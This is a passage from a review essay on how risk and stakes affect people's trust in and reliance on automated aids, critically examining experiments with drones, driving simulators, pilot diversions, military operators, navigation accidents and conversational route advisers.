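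Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, describes an experiment that avoids this problem by varying only how much money participants could lose. Each of the thirty participants received $50 and then used four drones to defend a no-fly zone for seven minutes. An automated teammate with four drones of its own guarded the neighbouring area. Participants could leave the teammate to guard that area or send their own drones into it. Those who scored below a set target would lose $10 in the low-risk group and $40 in the high-risk group.

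Participants in the high-risk group intervened in the teammate's area more often. Shaw treats these interventions as a behavioural measure of trust, but they measure reliance. The summary of the experiment contains no trust ratings and describes no check that the high-risk group felt more at risk.

Shaw concludes that people may under-rely on automation when the stakes are high. The scoring rules make it possible to work out when an intervention was worthwhile. For the more valuable of the two types of enemy, participants gained 50 points if the teammate destroyed it, gained 30 if they destroyed it themselves in the teammate's area, and lost 30 if it got through:

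- If the teammate would have destroyed the enemy anyway, intervening cost 20 points.
- If the teammate would have missed it, intervening gained 60 points.

Intervening therefore improved the score if the teammate would have missed more than one enemy in four. The other type of enemy was worth half as many points, so the threshold was the same. This calculation leaves out any harm from taking drones away from the participant's own area.

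Shaw does not give the teammate's success rate, but more enemies got through its area than through the participants', so some of the interventions were probably justified. The break-even point also helps explain why the report found no significantly higher score in the high-risk group, even though fewer enemies got through in that group. The points gained by stopping extra enemies may have roughly matched the points lost on unnecessary interventions.

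The size of the possible loss did not change which choice gave the best chance of reaching the target, so a perfectly calculating participant would have used the teammate in the same way for $10 as for $40. But real participants may think watching two areas is worth the effort only for the larger sum, and would then intervene more without trusting the teammate any less.

Satterfield is more cautious in *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a dissertation from the same university and probably about the same experiment. Satterfield's two studies gave mixed results on whether trust falls as risk rises, but they supported the prediction that people trust automation less after seeing it fail in training.

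### Seventy metres up

Hoesterey and Onnasch's virtual-reality task is set on another planet. The participant rides in a capsule to a stalled transmitter and has to walk across a ramp to reset it. Some atmospheric conditions damage the ramp unless the participant first gives it the right protective coating. If the coating is wrong, the ramp cracks, and a participant who does not hurry back falls for 1.5 seconds before the scene fades to white. The ramp is half a metre above the ground on some trials and 70 metres on others.

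An aid helped participants identify the atmospheric condition. For 34 of the 65 participants, it named the exact condition and the coating to use. For the other 31, it only narrowed the possibilities from six to three, so they had to take readings to find the answer. Both versions were always right, but participants did not know this, and the instructions told them to verify every diagnosis.

Participants saw much more risk on the high ramp, but their trust in the aid did not differ between the two heights. Those who received an exact diagnosis nevertheless took more of the readings needed to confirm it when the ramp was high. They also checked less as the experiment went on, with a steeper decline near the ground. Participants with the other aid needed the readings anyway and took about as many at either height.

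This is the clearest evidence that danger makes people check more, because the height did not change the aid, the readings or the time needed to take them. A researcher using only the questionnaires would have concluded that danger made no difference.

The effect was not large, however, and the test of whether height mattered more with the exact diagnosis was only just significant. The researchers had also excluded three people as outliers because they never checked the aid, even when faced with the 70-metre drop. These three almost certainly had the exact diagnosis, since participants without it needed readings to do the task. Including them would have weakened the result, perhaps enough to make it non-significant.

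Even on the high ramp, participants with the exact diagnosis checked less than those who needed the readings. Hoesterey and Onnasch call this inappropriate, and it did go against the instructions. But the aid never made a mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra checking at 70 metres would have caught one.

### Rain, swerves and a car that fails

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) measured trust and reliance together in a driving simulator. Forty people supervised a self-driving car on a motorway, knowing they might have to take over. They could watch YouTube on a tablet in the meantime. Reliance meant leaving the automation on and not watching the road. The task did not involve choosing a route.

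The low-risk drive was sunny and uneventful. In the high-risk drive, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their fee depended on how well they drove. Trust and reliance were both much lower in the high-risk drive. Average trust was 3.77 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.72 in the low-risk drive. Drivers took manual control an average of 3.3 times instead of 1.3, and spent 27% of their time looking at the video instead of 42%.

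The results of the high-risk drive are hard to interpret because it combined three changes, and the swerves are evidence about the car. A driver who sees the car drift has a good reason to trust it less, whatever the weather or the fee. The swerves also weighed heavily in the trust ratings because drivers gave these 10 seconds and 90 seconds after each swerve, so half the ratings came just after one. The two extra takeovers may also have been a reaction to the drive's four swerves alone.

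Every driver did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this would have worked against their findings, because trust usually grows with use. That is reasonable for trust, but drivers may also have looked at the video less in the second drive because they had grown tired of it. Reversing the order for half of the drivers would have ruled this out.

In a third drive, the car failed seriously, twice swerving into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early for half the drivers and late for the others. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one. The difference was not significant, but with 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points or more.

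Among drivers whose car failed early, trust recovered fully by the end of the drive, and they went back to watching the road about as little as before. Ebinger and colleagues are concerned that drivers lose some of the benefits of automation while their trust recovers, and suggest helping them to recalibrate that trust. The opposite concern, that drivers regain trust too quickly, seems at least as serious. A car that leaves its lane twice in five kilometres may do so again, and these drivers had no indication that it had been repaired. On a real motorway, a driver who went back to the video a few minutes later would be trusting the car too much.

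### When higher stakes lead to more mistakes

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found, contrary to expectation, that people were less careful with wrong advice when more depended on it. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 pictures alone, then judged them again with advice that was right 70% of the time.

In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could earn a bonus of £1.50, with 75% accuracy needed for the full amount. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50, and the full amount required 90% accuracy. Participants in the high-stakes group took longer over their decisions but accepted more of the wrong advice. The two groups trusted the aid about equally.

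The bonus rules make this harder to explain. Someone in the high-stakes group who copied every piece of advice would have been right 70% of the time and earned no bonus, because accuracy below 75% paid nothing. The same strategy would have earned about £1 in the low-stakes group. The high-stakes group therefore had more reason to question the aid.

This group may not have felt the stakes. Both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, which may mean that the story and the money made no difference or that the scale was too limited to show one. The longer decision times suggest that something changed, but a participant trying to reach 90% accuracy would also slow down without feeling that a patient's life was at risk.

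Johnson also reports that under high stakes, longer deliberation went together with more deference to wrong advice. The published figures show something weaker. They concern cases in which a participant had been right alone and the aid was wrong. In the low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra time multiplied the odds of keeping the right answer by 3.09. The high-stakes group's figure comes from multiplying this by the interaction term:

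3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99

Longer deliberation helped people resist wrong advice when the stakes were low but had no effect when they were high.

Much larger experiments had a more encouraging result. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six difficult questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could decline to answer any question, and in some conditions they could consult an AI system that was nearly always wrong. When money was at stake, they gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

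In an experiment with 843 people, the money reduced the average number of times participants consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and refusals to answer rose from 2% to 8%. People with no AI to consult still did much better, answering about 28% correctly.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. When nearly all the advice is wrong, participants do better by consulting it less, even if they can't recognize which answers are wrong. Johnson's participants could not improve this way, because most of the advice they received was right and they had to pick out the bad diagnoses. Higher stakes may make people warier of an aid in general without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues also reminded participants of the money before every question in this experiment, whereas Johnson's bonus depended on accuracy over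 the whole task.

### Does automation change how much risk people take?

The discussion so far has covered how danger affects reliance, but an aid could also change how much danger a person is willing to accept. This would affect the choice between a short, exposed road and a long, safe one. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, studied this with a balloon task. Each pump earns a little money, but the balloon bursts at an unpredictable point, and a participant who has not stopped by then loses the earnings from that balloon. The number of pumps on balloons that did not burst measures risk-taking.

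In the first of three experiments, 55 students stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps when they inflated the balloon themselves and 14.8 when the computer did it. Chen and Zhang attribute the difference to the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects. A simpler explanation is that a person pumping by hand can stop by doing nothing, while a person watching the computer has to press a key in time. It makes sense to press early because the computer pumps every 0.3 seconds.

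Being more cautious also cost the students money. If every bursting point from the 2nd to the 45th pump was equally likely, the best plan was to stop after 22 or 23 pumps.

In the second experiment, with 43 students, the computer always did the pumping, and its share of the decision to start varied across three levels of automation. Students felt less in control as its share grew, with average ratings falling from 5.1 to 3.8 out of 7. They also stopped slightly earlier, with an average difference of 1.2 pumps between the lowest and highest levels.

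The third experiment added a warning that appeared when the balloon had reached about half its capacity. The warning had an 80%, 50% or 20% chance of appearing, depending on the trial. The 51 students made 37.4 pumps on average at the highest reliability and 32.5 at the lowest, which Chen and Zhang interpret as greater risk-taking. But a warning at the 25th pump meant that the balloon would burst somewhere between the 45th and the 56th, so a student who had learned this from practice could safely keep pumping. The number of burst balloons did not differ significantly. The students probably pumped more because they were better informed, rather than because they were more willing to take risks.

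The same problem would arise in a routing task. If drivers with a reliable hazard detector take the shorter, more dangerous road more often, they may have become reckless, or they may know that the road is clear that day. To tell which, the researcher has to compare how often drivers come to harm as well as how often they take the road.

### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | People analysed | What raised the risk | Trust in the aid | Reliance on the aid |
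|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw | 30 | A larger possible loss of money | Not reported | Lower |
| Hoesterey and Onnasch | 65 | A higher ramp | No difference | Lower, with an exact diagnosis |
| Petersen and colleagues | 27 | Fog | Hardly changed | Not reported |
| Petersen and colleagues | 27 | False alarms | Lower | Not reported |
| Ebinger and colleagues | 40 | Rain, swerves and money | Lower | Lower |
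| Johnson | 52 | A larger bonus and a worse disease | No difference | Higher, when the advice was wrong |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 843 | Money for each answer | Not reported | Lower |

Most of the disagreement about trust comes from differences in the kind of risk. Trust fell in the two cases where the aid performed badly, by swerving or giving false alarms. It stayed about the same when only the consequences or the surroundings became worse. We would expect this if people understand the question, since a long drop is not evidence about whether a diagnosis is correct. It also fits the link between relational risk and low trust mentioned earlier.

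Some of the remaining conflict comes from comparing ratings with actions, as with the two Convoy Leader experiments. Danger may also affect how closely ratings and actions are related. Chancey and colleagues found that trust helped explain whether people complied with an aid, but only in the group threatened with a longer session. If that is generally true, the correlation between trust and reliance in Patton's review may be weak partly because most participants had little to lose. This can't be determined from the review without information about the stakes in each study.

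Differences in what participants could check seem to best explain the conflicting results on reliance. On the high ramp, more effort produced more information, because each reading helped to confirm or reject the diagnosis. Shaw's participants could send in their own drones. Johnson's had only the picture they had already seen, and looking at it longer revealed nothing new. A worried person who cannot find out more may well defer to the aid, if only to share the blame. Johnson also mentions this possibility, but nobody has tested it by offering a useful check to some participants and withholding it from others.

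Small samples make all these comparisons less certain. If Shaw's 30 participants were split evenly, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about one standard deviation, which is very large for this kind of research. For Johnson's 52 participants, the threshold is about 0.8 standard deviations. Experiments of this size miss many real effects, and those they do find tend to look larger than they are. Ebinger and colleagues also cite a navigation study in which riskier situations did not reduce reliance. Counting the studies on either side would be a mistake without knowing how large an effect each could have detected.

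A routing task could separate these explanations fairly easily. Every participant would see the same maps and receive the same advice, some of it wrong. The experimenter would vary the money lost when the convoy is hit, and would let only half the participants open a newer report before choosing. Participants would rate separately how dangerous the road seemed and how risky it felt to depend on the aid. If higher stakes reduced acceptance of wrong advice only among people who could open the report, the improvement would depend on the opportunity to check. If higher stakes reduced acceptance of right and wrong advice equally in both groups, they would have made people more suspicious of the aid without making them better at judging its advice.

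## Do the findings hold for real operators and real routes?

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers with little to lose. A result obtained this way can carry over to real work in more than one sense. Suppose that students choose a bad route 10% of the time on their own and 40% of the time when an aid suggests it:

- The size of the effect carries over if a suggestion also adds about 30 percentage points among working dispatchers.
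- The direction carries over if a suggestion makes dispatchers more likely to choose the bad route, by any amount.
- The mechanism carries over if dispatchers go wrong for the same reason as students, for example because they examine the suggested route less critically than the alternatives.

A manager who wants to predict accidents needs to know the size of an effect, while a designer choosing between two displays may need only its direction. Anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know what causes it, because a warning that wakes up a bored student will not help a dispatcher who accepted the route to comply with a company rule.

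### What changes outside the laboratory

Experience alone may not protect real operators from relying too much on an aid. In the flight-planning experiment, Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the airline pilots' performance and the amount or type of flying they had done. But all 30 pilots were experienced, so this does not show how novices would have performed. The special operations personnel who used Convoy Leader chose differently from students, though the groups also differed in age and background.

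Real aids also fail less often than simulated ones. A dispatcher who plans 20 routes a day with an aid that is wrong once in 1,000 routes would see a wrong suggestion about once every 50 working days, or about five a year. A laboratory participant may see five in ten minutes. People who have never seen an aid fail are more inclined to accept its advice unchecked, so experiments with frequent errors may underestimate how likely operators are to accept a wrong route.

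Long experience with an aid could also teach operators when to doubt it. A real aid tends to have particular weaknesses, such as out-of-date information on road closures, and someone who uses it for years can learn them. Participants have little chance to do so in an hour, especially if the experimenter has placed the errors at random.

The effect of accountability is harder to predict. Someone who expects to explain a decision to an investigator may check more carefully, or may follow the approved system because that is easier to defend. The risk of real harm should encourage checking, as the high virtual ramp did, but participants' sense of risk on the ramp faded within one session. A driver who takes the same dangerous road every week for years may hardly notice the danger.

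### Pilots choosing another airport

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 professional pilots on diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its destination and the pilot has to choose another airport. The pilots used a flight simulator with a sidestick, throttle and other cockpit controls. A tablet beside it listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival.

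Eight pilots used each of four versions of the tablet. One only listed the information. Another recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. A third gave continuous support, highlighting possible problems at each airport throughout the flight but recommending nothing. The last gave continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In the most informative of the three scenarios, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without accounting for traffic. Other flights to Hamburg would also need somewhere to land, and in the real event the scenario was based on, Hanover filled up. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the aid considered only what was in the table, and any pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room.

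| Version of the aid | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Avoided Hanover for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuous support | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Pilots who received only recommendations were significantly more likely to choose Hanover without considering traffic than pilots who had only the information (p = .02 one-sided, .04 two-sided). The pilots who received only recommendations could have discovered the problem by asking, so this counts as over-reliance.

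The effect is in the same direction as in the earlier flight-planning experiment, where the effect of an automatic suggestion could easily have been chance. An analysis that combines the two experiments, but compares pilots only with others in the same experiment, gives a p value of about .01. This is fairly good evidence that a poor recommendation can mislead professionals too.

The size of the increase is far less certain. It was 63 percentage points in one experiment and 30 in the other, and both teams had chosen a case in which the aid was likely to mislead. Zhang and colleagues' confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' rates runs from 0.92, a slight reduction, to 39, a very large increase.

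The table also gives reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that recommendations kept pilots from thinking beyond the limits of the system. Two of the eight pilots who received only information avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer and did not discuss traffic at Hanover, so they may have made a good choice without noticing the danger. If we count only the pilots who avoided Hanover because of traffic, the comparison is five of eight with information only against two of eight with recommendations. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

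The pilots' comments as they worked give the explanation some support. Of the eight pilots who received only recommendations, just three set them aside and looked for their own options, and both pilots who thought of traffic were among these three. The earlier pilots also seem to have examined the weather more narrowly because they started from the computer's answer.

Continuous support had a different effect. Four of the eight pilots who used it chose Hanover, although the aid made no recommendation. The aid had marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. Pilots without the highlighting dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it. An experiment that records only whether people accept a suggestion would miss this influence.

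Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding continuous support to recommendations can reduce over-reliance. The evidence is weak, because six pilots made the mistake with recommendations alone and three made it with recommendations and continuous support, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Another scenario shows why it is risky to rely on what professionals say they would do. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Four pilots who discussed the case beforehand said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife rather than land in Casablanca. In the simulator, 31 of 32 pilots chose Casablanca, about ten minutes closer than Faro. The aid favoured Casablanca, but seven of the eight pilots who got information without advice chose it too, so the urgency probably mattered more than the advice.

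#### A second pilot

Each pilot in the diversion experiment worked alone, whereas airliners normally have two pilots. A second pilot should help, but how much depends on whether the two make mistakes independently. If they do, and each has a 75% chance of overlooking the traffic, as in the group with recommendations, both would overlook it 56% of the time. With a 12.5% chance each, that falls to less than 2%.

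Two pilots who see the same recommendation are unlikely to reach independent decisions. One participant explained that a captain should avoid naming a preferred airport first, because the first officer will probably agree and the crew will lose the benefit of a second opinion. An aid that recommends an airport to both pilots at the start creates the same problem. Several participants suggested that the aid should show its recommendation only after they had reached their own decision.

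### Army aviators and drone operators

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory ran the two experiments below with military operators. Neither used a routing task, but they can still show whether trained operators use or trust a less reliable system less, and whether their trust ratings predict what they do.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and answered communications, all at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to the automation, which was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two.

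The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels, and their trust ratings did not predict how much they used it. These results fit the weak link between trust and reliance in Patton's review, but an experiment this small could not have detected a link that weak. With one average per person, a correlation among 17 people has to exceed about 0.48 to be significant, more than three times the review's average correlation.

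The aviators also had little time to notice the difference in reliability. If an automated system made ten decisions in a trial, one with 90% reliability would have about a 19% chance of making at least as many errors as one with 70% reliability. The researchers also created the difference partly by changing how quickly the automation responded, and a slow response is easier to tolerate than a wrong route.

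Using both systems equally may even have been sensible. Aviators scored higher when they used more automation, and someone with three other tasks may find a system useful even if it is right only 70% of the time. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels of reliability good enough.

The type of task mattered much more. Aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch on the automation when they reported a higher workload. This supports the idea that busy people accept help whatever they think of it. But the researchers did not assign people to high or low workload when the prompts appeared, so something else about those moments could explain the link.

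#### Tired drone operators

*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by Wilson, Long and colleagues at the same laboratory, tested 22 Army drone operators in the simulator the Army uses for its Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. On a 60-minute mission, each operator searched for an important target while an aid reported the positions of armoured vehicles. The operator had to confirm or deny each report. False alarms made up 10% of the reports for half the operators and 30% for the other half.

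Two standard trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups. On a single question, operators with the more accurate aid were more likely to say they would believe it over themselves when they were uncertain. The researchers recorded how operators used the aid but did not report how that use compared between the groups, so the experiment gives no evidence about reliance.

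Accuracy seemed to affect trust more when operators were tired. The least tired operators rated the more accurate aid 0.41 points higher, those in the middle 1.38 points higher and the most tired 5.02 points higher. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people become more sensitive to an aid's failures because monitoring it takes effort they can't spare.

This is possible, but the sample is too small to establish it. Splitting 22 people by two levels of accuracy and three of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average. The operators also rated their fatigue after the mission, so the poor aid may have tired them out by repeatedly sending them to look for vehicles that weren't there. That could explain why the most tired operators distrusted the poor aid, but not why they trusted the good one so much. Nearly everyone had already worked a day of 12 hours or more, so there was no rested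 group for comparison.

Wilson and colleagues had planned to test 34 people, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. With 11 people in each group, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.25 standard deviations. Their results and those from the 17 aviators do not show that professionals ignore an aid's reliability. It would also be wrong to assume that the effects found in students will be as large in soldiers.

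### Following a vehicle and walking beside a robot

Convoy operations involve driving as well as choosing roads. In *Analysis of trust in autonomy for convoy operations*, Gremillion, Metcalfe and colleagues (2016) studied people who followed a lead vehicle in a simulator and could switch on an automated system to keep their vehicle in its lane and control its speed. Drivers with a poorer system used it less over time, while use of a better system declined less and sometimes grew. Features of the course also strongly influenced when drivers used the automation.

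Gremillion and colleagues describe the decline as a loss of trust, although they observed only use. The drivers did not choose a route, but their behaviour suggests that an average over a session can hide a change in reliance. A person who over-relies on a poor aid in the first few minutes may have largely stopped using it by the end.

People are not necessarily more careful when they move through a real space. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2012) taped mazes onto tarpaulins about three metres square. Twelve people walked beside a small robot and steered it with a gamepad while a tablet on the robot recommended each turn. An experimenter secretly chose the recommendations. Participants could see the whole maze, which was easy enough to solve without help, and their pay depended partly on speed.

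Each participant made four runs. The robot's advice was good on the first and last. On one of the middle runs it led participants the long way round, and on the other it led them to a dead end or into an endless loop before correcting itself. Six people received the wrong directions immediately after the good first run, and five of them followed the robot all the way. Trust and obedience appeared to fall after bad advice and recover after good advice, as they did among the Seattle drivers, though these changes were not statistically significant.

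Over the whole experiment, participants rejected only 38 of 514 directions, or about 7%. Many of the directions were right, and when someone left the recommended path, the robot gave new directions from wherever they had gone. The 93% acceptance rate therefore does not measure how often participants accepted bad advice.

Mason and colleagues conclude that people generally trusted the robot more than their own judgement. Another explanation is that participants never worked out a route of their own, since following the arrows took no effort and a dead end meant only a short walk. If so, participants were reluctant to check when a mistake mattered little, and that reluctance might not carry over to a soldier following a robot through a minefield.

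Participants in experiments may also be more suspicious than people outside the laboratory. At least one person in the maze assumed that the researchers had programmed the robot to mislead him, and they had arranged for him to get bad advice. Few drivers suspect their navigation device of misleading them on purpose, so the laboratory result could underestimate how much they rely on it.

### Navigation accidents

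In September 2017, a truck driver drove an 18-wheeler along a pedestrian boardwalk in New Jersey for nearly three miles before a police officer stopped him. He said he had only been following his GPS, according to FleetOwner's *Four reasons your drivers trust their devices even when they lie* (2017). It was the second time in two months that a truck had driven on the boardwalk.

The case shows that a professional driver can continue along an obviously unsuitable route well after the first wrong turn, but not how often this happens. The driver's explanation has the same weakness as those in the illegal-turn experiment, since someone who has just damaged a boardwalk has a reason to blame the device.

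Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, collected such cases by searching English-language news published since 2010. They found 158 separate incidents involving navigation devices, in which 52 people died. They could identify a technological cause in 120 of the incidents. The most common, in 64 cases, was missing or incorrect information about a road, such as its surface, width or bridge height. Only five involved a traffic rule such as a ban on left turns.

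These errors differ from most errors in routing tasks, where a participant can usually find the correct information on the screen. A driver may not be able to tell that a dirt road becomes impassable 20 kilometres ahead. Following the device onto that road is a mistake, but it is over-reliance only if the driver had some other warning.

*Fatal GPS Misdirection in Rio's Favelas* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes how navigation apps sent drivers in Rio de Janeiro into gang-controlled areas, where people were shot. A visitor may have no way to recognize such an area in time. Better calibration would not have helped much unless it had led drivers to ask someone local before setting out.

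Other accidents in Lin and colleagues' collection had little to do with accepting a suggestion. Distraction played a part in 21 fatal incidents, nearly half of the total. In one, a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. In another incident, a driver instructed by a device to turn right turned onto railway tracks that ran beside a motorway entrance. The direction may have been correct but was ambiguous. A routing task that scores only accepted and rejected suggestions would miss both kinds of accident.

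About 78% of the drivers whose origin was known were away from their home area. This seems to agree with the finding that drivers gave more weight to their own knowledge in Seattle, a city they knew, but people also use navigation more when they travel. Nobody knows what share of all driving with these devices is done by visitors. If it were 78%, visitors would be no more likely than locals to have such an accident.

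News reports are also biased towards accidents, because a truck wedged under a bridge is more newsworthy than a driver who notices the warning sign and turns round. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may overrepresent deaths and cannot show how common these incidents are. Experimenters can still use it to choose which situations to simulate, and low bridges and unpaved roads deserve more attention than they have received.

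### Two crews and a controller

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, according to the official German investigation (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). Each aircraft had an automated system that warned of an approaching collision and gave the pilots an instruction to climb or descend. The Tupolev's system gave an instruction to climb, but a controller on the ground had already told the crew to descend, and they followed the controller. The 757 crew descended as their own system instructed.

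This is the collision Pearson and colleagues had in mind when they repeated Convoy Leader. In both cases, a person and a machine gave opposite advice about which way to go. But the crew may have followed the controller for reasons other than a preference for human advice. The Tupolev's captain had already ordered the descent when the warning to climb arrived, according to RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*. The controller also gave the wrong position for the other aircraft, which may have led the crew to think that a third plane was nearby.

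Aviation Safety Network also lists incomplete and partly contradictory regulations on the warning system among the causes. A crew taught a clear rule to obey the warning might have acted differently, even with the same opinion of controllers and machines. In Convoy Leader, by contrast, participants have no rule about which source to follow and can take as long as they like.

Having colleagues in the cockpit did not prevent the accident. In the dialogue published by BFU, one of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the system "says climb", and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew continued to descend. An experiment with one participant at a screen cannot show why a crew fails to act on a warning that one of its members has noticed.

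The collision also depended on the other crew, because the 757's descent was safe only if the Tupolev did not descend too. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that, according to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, collision-avoidance warnings take precedence over everything except fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground. Such a rule works best if both crews follow it.

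Ordinary routes can have a similar problem. SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes how navigation systems send holiday traffic from a congested Swiss motorway into nearby villages, where residents can no longer get through. A detour that is best for one driver may be a poor choice if a thousand drivers take it. Likewise, Hanover was a reasonable airport for a single diverted flight. In most routing tasks the experimenter fixes the correct route in advance, so the tasks leave out cases where good advice becomes bad because too many people follow it.

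### Aids that converse and explain

The aids in most routing tasks give one suggestion, sometimes with a fixed explanation. A conversational AI system can answer questions, respond to objections and change its recommendation. The two error rates can still be measured, because the final route is either right or wrong, but the conversation before the choice is harder to control and interpret.

The diversion aid used a hand-tuned formula and could not converse, but some pilots negotiated with it by changing the criteria for its recommendations. Several did this because it had not recommended the airport they preferred. Those who got the recommendation they wanted took it as confirmation, but it was poor evidence because they had changed the criteria until they got it. A person could do much the same with a conversational system by repeating an objection until the system changes its answer.

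The log of such an exchange would look like careful checking. In the space capsule simulation, every click opened a reading that could show the aid was wrong, whereas a question to a conversational aid may produce only another statement from the same source. If the aid has the wrong position for a storm, it can give five consistent but wrong answers about it. Researchers should therefore record separately whether participants questioned the aid and whether they consulted anything else.

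Being able to ask questions also helps only people who know what to ask. Seventeen of the 32 pilots wanted to know what the diversion aid took into account, while only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. A conversational version could have told a pilot that it ignored traffic at Hanover, but a pilot who asked about traffic would already have thought of the problem. The pilots who most needed the information might have asked about fuel and weather, received accurate answers and landed at Hanover with more confidence.

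Free conversation creates a practical problem too, because no two participants receive quite the same advice. One may get a persuasive defence of a bad route while another gets an explanation that expresses doubt. If one group accepts the route more often, the cause could be the aid's design or what it happened to say. An experimenter could fix the recommended route and the facts available to the aid but leave the conversation open, then have independent raters judge each explanation for accuracy and persuasiveness.

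The most useful comparison would use four groups. Two would receive a fixed recommendation, and two could discuss the recommendation with the aid. One group in each pair could also open a separate source, such as a traffic report that the aid had not used. If conversation led participants to accept fewer wrong recommendations only when they also opened the report, it would have helped by prompting them to check. If conversation made them less likely to open the report, the aid would have sounded more helpful but left them less protected against its mistakes.
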